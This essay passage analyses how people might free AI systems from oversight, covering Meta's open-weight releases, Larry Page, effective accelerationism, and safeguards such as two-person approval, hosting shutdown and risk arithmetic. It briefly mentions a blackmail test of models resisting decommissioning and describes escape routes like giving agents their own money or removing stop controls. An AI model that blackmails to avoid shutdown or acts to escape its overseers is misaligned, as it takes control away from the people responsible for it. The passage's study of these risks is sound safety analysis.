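Even a low rate of misbehaviour matters more when nobody is watching, because a supervisor might have noticed the first lapse and corrected it. If a freed AI faced one serious temptation a week and gave in 1% of the time, it would have about a 41% chance of giving in at least once in a year (1 − 0.99^52). Real temptations are probably rarer than that, since the researchers designed theirs to be hard to resist.

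The blackmail test also does not cover an AI that has no legitimate operator. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the retrained model decides to accept its own decommissioning, largely because the company's leaders have approved it. A freed AI has no such leaders, and the person who freed it may have told it that its developer has no right to shut it down. Developers could train a model to stop taking on work and contact its developer if it finds itself without a legitimate operator. An idealist could train that habit away, but one who trusts the model's judgement might leave it alone.

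## How should safeguards be combined when motives are mixed or unknown?

The programmer who thinks a model is a slave and the trading firm that misses its dealers each have one motive, but real people and companies often have several. This makes it harder to apply the counterfactual test, which asks whether they would go ahead even if every rival verifiably stopped.

### Meta's open weights

Meta has published the weights of some models and kept others closed. In 2023, two of its research leaders, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, wanted to release Llama 2 widely. Fortune (2024) reports that they expected openness to improve the model faster and at lower cost, which could help Meta catch up with its rivals. A year later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued on principle that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. But *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*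 (Nolan, 2025) reports that he also said publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue. The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away* reports that he was even willing to publish a model that cost $10 billion if it passed safety tests and benefited everyone involved.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026, though he promised that open models would follow (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model as likely "high risk" for chemical and biological harm before safeguards. In October Meta launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and a few days later published the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Alexandr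 Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

Publishing weights does not give an AI autonomy, but it lets anyone else do so. Would Meta still publish if its rivals verifiably stopped competing? Its record suggests that it publishes most freely when it is behind. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the company's return to openness may be an attempt to regain momentum. The licence for the October model also looks commercial, since companies that deploy it and make more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*).

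Concern for safety would explain much of the same record, because a company's strongest model is usually also its most dangerous. Reviews by an independent board could separate the two explanations. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the board will approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them. If the board judged Muse Wonder safe to publish and Meta still kept it closed, safety would no longer explain the decision. If Meta published the best model in the world to its own serious disadvantage, that would be strong evidence of principle.

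A regulator may not need to know why Meta publishes its models. A ban on publishing models above some level of ability would probably bind Meta whatever its motive, because Meta has shareholders and assets, and the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the EU's AI rules.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejects the idea that a superintelligence should decide what is best for humanity. But Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Meta's path is "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". Even if Zuckerberg is sincere, Aguirre could be right about the result, because people who download the weights do not have to share Zuckerberg's aims.

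### Larry Page and his digital heirs

Larry Page co-founded Google, one of the main competitors in AI. The best-known account of his views comes from Elon Musk, who testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans.

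Musk had a stake in the outcome when he testified. He wanted more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI's lawyer attributed the suit to "sour grapes" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk told the jury that the only way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, but later acknowledged that his own AI company is for-profit (Axios, 2026, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*).

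Max Tegmark heard Musk and Page argue and described the dispute in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, so Musk did not invent the story for the trial. Tegmark was not fully independent either, because his institute had received money from Musk. In his version, Page thought digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. This is much milder than accepting extinction. A person with this view might change his mind if he saw evidence that freed AIs would not do good, but the same evidence would give someone content with extinction no reason to reconsider.

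Page's conduct looks more like a competitor's. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, when Page was Google's chief executive, and has kept control of its strongest models. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, Google's managers brought Page back to advise them, and the company soon launched its own chatbot.

The counterfactual test gives no clear answer for Page. His reported belief suggests he might free an AI even without rivals, but none of his known actions suggest this. Letters or messages from the time would help, especially any about what Google should do once it had a very capable system. A shareholder vote on a pause might also help, because Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin have long held about half the votes in Google's parent company. If they voted against a pause that every rival had verifiably accepted, fear of those rivals could not be the reason, though profit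 still could.

A founder can do far more than an ordinary employee to free an AI, because staff are used to following the founder's instructions. A laboratory that requires two people to approve any copying of weights should therefore apply the rule to its founders too. The second person should be someone the founders cannot dismiss.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose online movement that began in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted anonymously as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in 2023. An early statement of the movement's principles says that the universe physically tends towards civilizations that capture more energy, and that markets and technology are the means. It also says that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological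 life. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expressed a related view in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023): "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution."

An accelerationist welcomes the competition that the trading firm in the first example regrets. If every rival verifiably stopped, a sincere accelerationist would consider it a disaster and have more reason to continue. Accelerationists are easy to mistake for competitors like the trading firm because both talk constantly about rivals, but an agreement to stop would reassure only the competitors.

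Many supporters probably aren't committed in this sense. Verdon founded a company that makes AI hardware, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so both could gain from lighter regulation. Others may just enjoy the jokes. To show conviction, supporters would have to act against their own interests, for example by opposing a rule that would protect their own company from competition. Andreessen's gift of $50,000 to Truth Terminal is weak evidence because the sum is small for a man of his wealth.

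Accelerationists have a serious argument for speed. If AI could cure a disease that kills a million people a year, a million people would die during a year's delay. That is a reason to develop the cure quickly, but not to let the AI control its own money or to make it impossible for anyone to stop it. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin proposed a compromise he called d/acc, which would speed up technologies that defend people, such as better cybersecurity. Accelerationists who care mainly about progress might accept such safeguards even if they would oppose a pause.

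### How each route feeds the other

Companies that release models to compete with each other also supply people who want to free an AI on principle. Andy Ayrey, an artist who wanted to do what a chatbot asked, built Truth Terminal on a Llama model from Meta, which wanted to catch up with its rivals. Companies now also compete over publishing weights. Lambert describes how Meta published Muse Spark Open before two smaller companies, Reflection and Mistral, could publish the weights of models they had just announced. He writes that without the Meta and Reflection models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

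The new models also need less outside help. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers. An idealist who owns two such computers does not need a hosting company, so cutting off the agent's hosting would not stop it, but cutting off its customers still might.

Belief can also intensify a race. Musk testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" He was probably exaggerating, since OpenAI had several founders with reasons of their own. But if he was even partly right, Page's hopes for digital life helped create a competitor whose chatbot later put pressure on Google.

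The belief that nobody can stop AI may do the most damage, because it can be self-fulfilling. The cautious firm described earlier keeps its human reviewers only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose it starts out 70% sure, but then its managers read that machine rule is inevitable and become only 50% sure. They dismiss the reviewers, the rival notices and does the same, and the prediction looks correct. People who want to race anyway can also use the belief as an excuse. One way to tell whether they really believe it is to ask what they would accept as proof that a pause was working.

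### Adding up the risks

Suppose, for illustration, that competition has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and idealists have an independent 5% chance. The chance that neither causes one is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 24%.

| | Competition | Idealists | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguards | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Halve the risk from competition | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
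| Also cut the risk from idealists | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Remove only the risk from competition | 0% | 5% | 5% |

With these numbers, competition deserves attention first, since halving its risk lowers the total by 9.5 percentage points. Then cutting the risk from idealists to 1% lowers it by another 3.6 points. An agreement between competitors alone, however good, can't bring the total below 5%.

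The risks are unlikely to be independent, but overlap changes the total only a little. The total would be 20% if idealists could cause a catastrophe only where competition had already caused one, and 25% if the two could never happen together. A safeguard's effect on the other risk matters more. If slowing the race also meant fewer powerful open models, the risk from idealists might fall to 3% while the risk from competition halved, and the total would be 12.7%. If the same slowdown left all the best models with two or three companies and angered enough people to double the risk from idealists, the total would be 19%. The slowdown would have no net benefit if the risk from idealists rose to about 15.6%.

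One disaster can also make another more likely. Sotala points out that a catastrophe that kills millions could weaken institutions and make it harder to coordinate, so that another out-of-control AI project might do even more damage. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe caused by competition is 20%, and the chance of one caused by idealists is 5% but rises to 20% after a catastrophe caused by competition. The chance of at least one catastrophe is still 24%, but the chance of both rises from 1% to 4%. Halving the risk from competition would cut the chance of both to 2%, so even someone who worries mainly about idealists has a reason to slow the race.

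### When safeguards get in each other's way

Tight access control may strengthen the convictions of people who distrust concentrated power. Zuckerberg told Axios that he worries more about centralization than about any specific risk others discuss. His essay objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He has a commercial reason to say this, and his views don't prove that closed models turn people into idealists. Still, the argument against centralization would surely attract more people if three companies controlled everything important.

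Inside a laboratory, access control probably still reduces the risk, even if it causes resentment. In the earlier example, 2,000 people could reach the weights and two of them would risk prison to free the model. If the company cut access to 40 people and resentment made each of them ten times as likely to act, the expected number willing to act would be only 0.4. The company would be worse off only if resentment made each person more than 50 times as likely to act. Outside the laboratory, new access rules don't reduce the number of people who already have an open-weight model, so if resentment doubles the share of them who would free it, the number of would-be releasers also doubles.

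Restricting access to the best models also leaves fewer companies in the race. That could make an agreement easier to reach and check, but each remaining company would have more to gain from winning. A government that restricts access should therefore negotiate limits on the companies that still have it.

An agreed slowdown can have a different side effect, which is to give defenders less time to prepare before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the closed laboratories stopped for three months and the publishers of open models did not, the gap would shrink to one month. The open models would be no stronger on any given date than without the slowdown, and might be a little weaker, because some developers train them on the output of closed models. But if hosting companies need three months with a stronger model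 to repair their systems, a one-month lead is not enough. To preserve the longer lead, the publishers of the best open models would have to join the slowdown, and Lambert's ranking implies that most of them are Chinese.

Zuckerberg warns that any policy that slows American releases, even by a month, could let foreign models race ahead. His warning is a better argument against delaying sales than against testing. A company that waits a month to release a finished model can keep using and improving it, so it loses customers for that month but no research time. That loss could still matter if developers got used to building on a foreign model in the meantime.

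Privacy can also conflict with containment. Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a private mode in which not even Meta can see what a user is doing. That would protect people from companies and governments, but it would hide an agent that nobody is in charge of. Agent credentials could reduce the conflict, because a provider can check them without reading what the agent writes.

### Choosing without knowing the motive

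A government can choose sensibly between safeguards without being sure of anyone's motive. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a laboratory head is a competitor and a 30% chance that he is a committed idealist. Suppose also that an agreement would stop 80% of competitors but no idealists, while better security would stop half of either group. The agreement then has a 56% chance of working, and better security has a 50% chance. The agreement is the better single choice as long as the government is more than 62.5% sure that he is a competitor. If the two measures work independently, using both has a 78% chance of success.

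The comparison changes if one kind of failure is harder to repair, as an ideological release can be. A government that cares mainly about irreversible harm might prefer the security measure even if it were 80% sure it was dealing with a competitor.

Rules about particular acts are useful when motives are mixed or unknown because they apply whatever the motive. A laboratory could require a second person's approval before anyone gives an agent its own money or removes its stop control. This rule would cover an ambitious manager as well as someone who believes AI should be free. Hosting companies could prepare together to shut down an agent without knowing whether its maker acted out of affection for it or to undercut a rival. Outside evaluators can also help in both cases, since they reassure competitors and give worried employees someone to tell.

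Developers can also take reversible steps before irreversible ones. Meta ran versions of Muse Spark as a service for about six months before it published any of the family's largest weights, and it gave the open version extra safety training. Such a delay is most useful if someone outside the company can then decide that the weights should stay closed.
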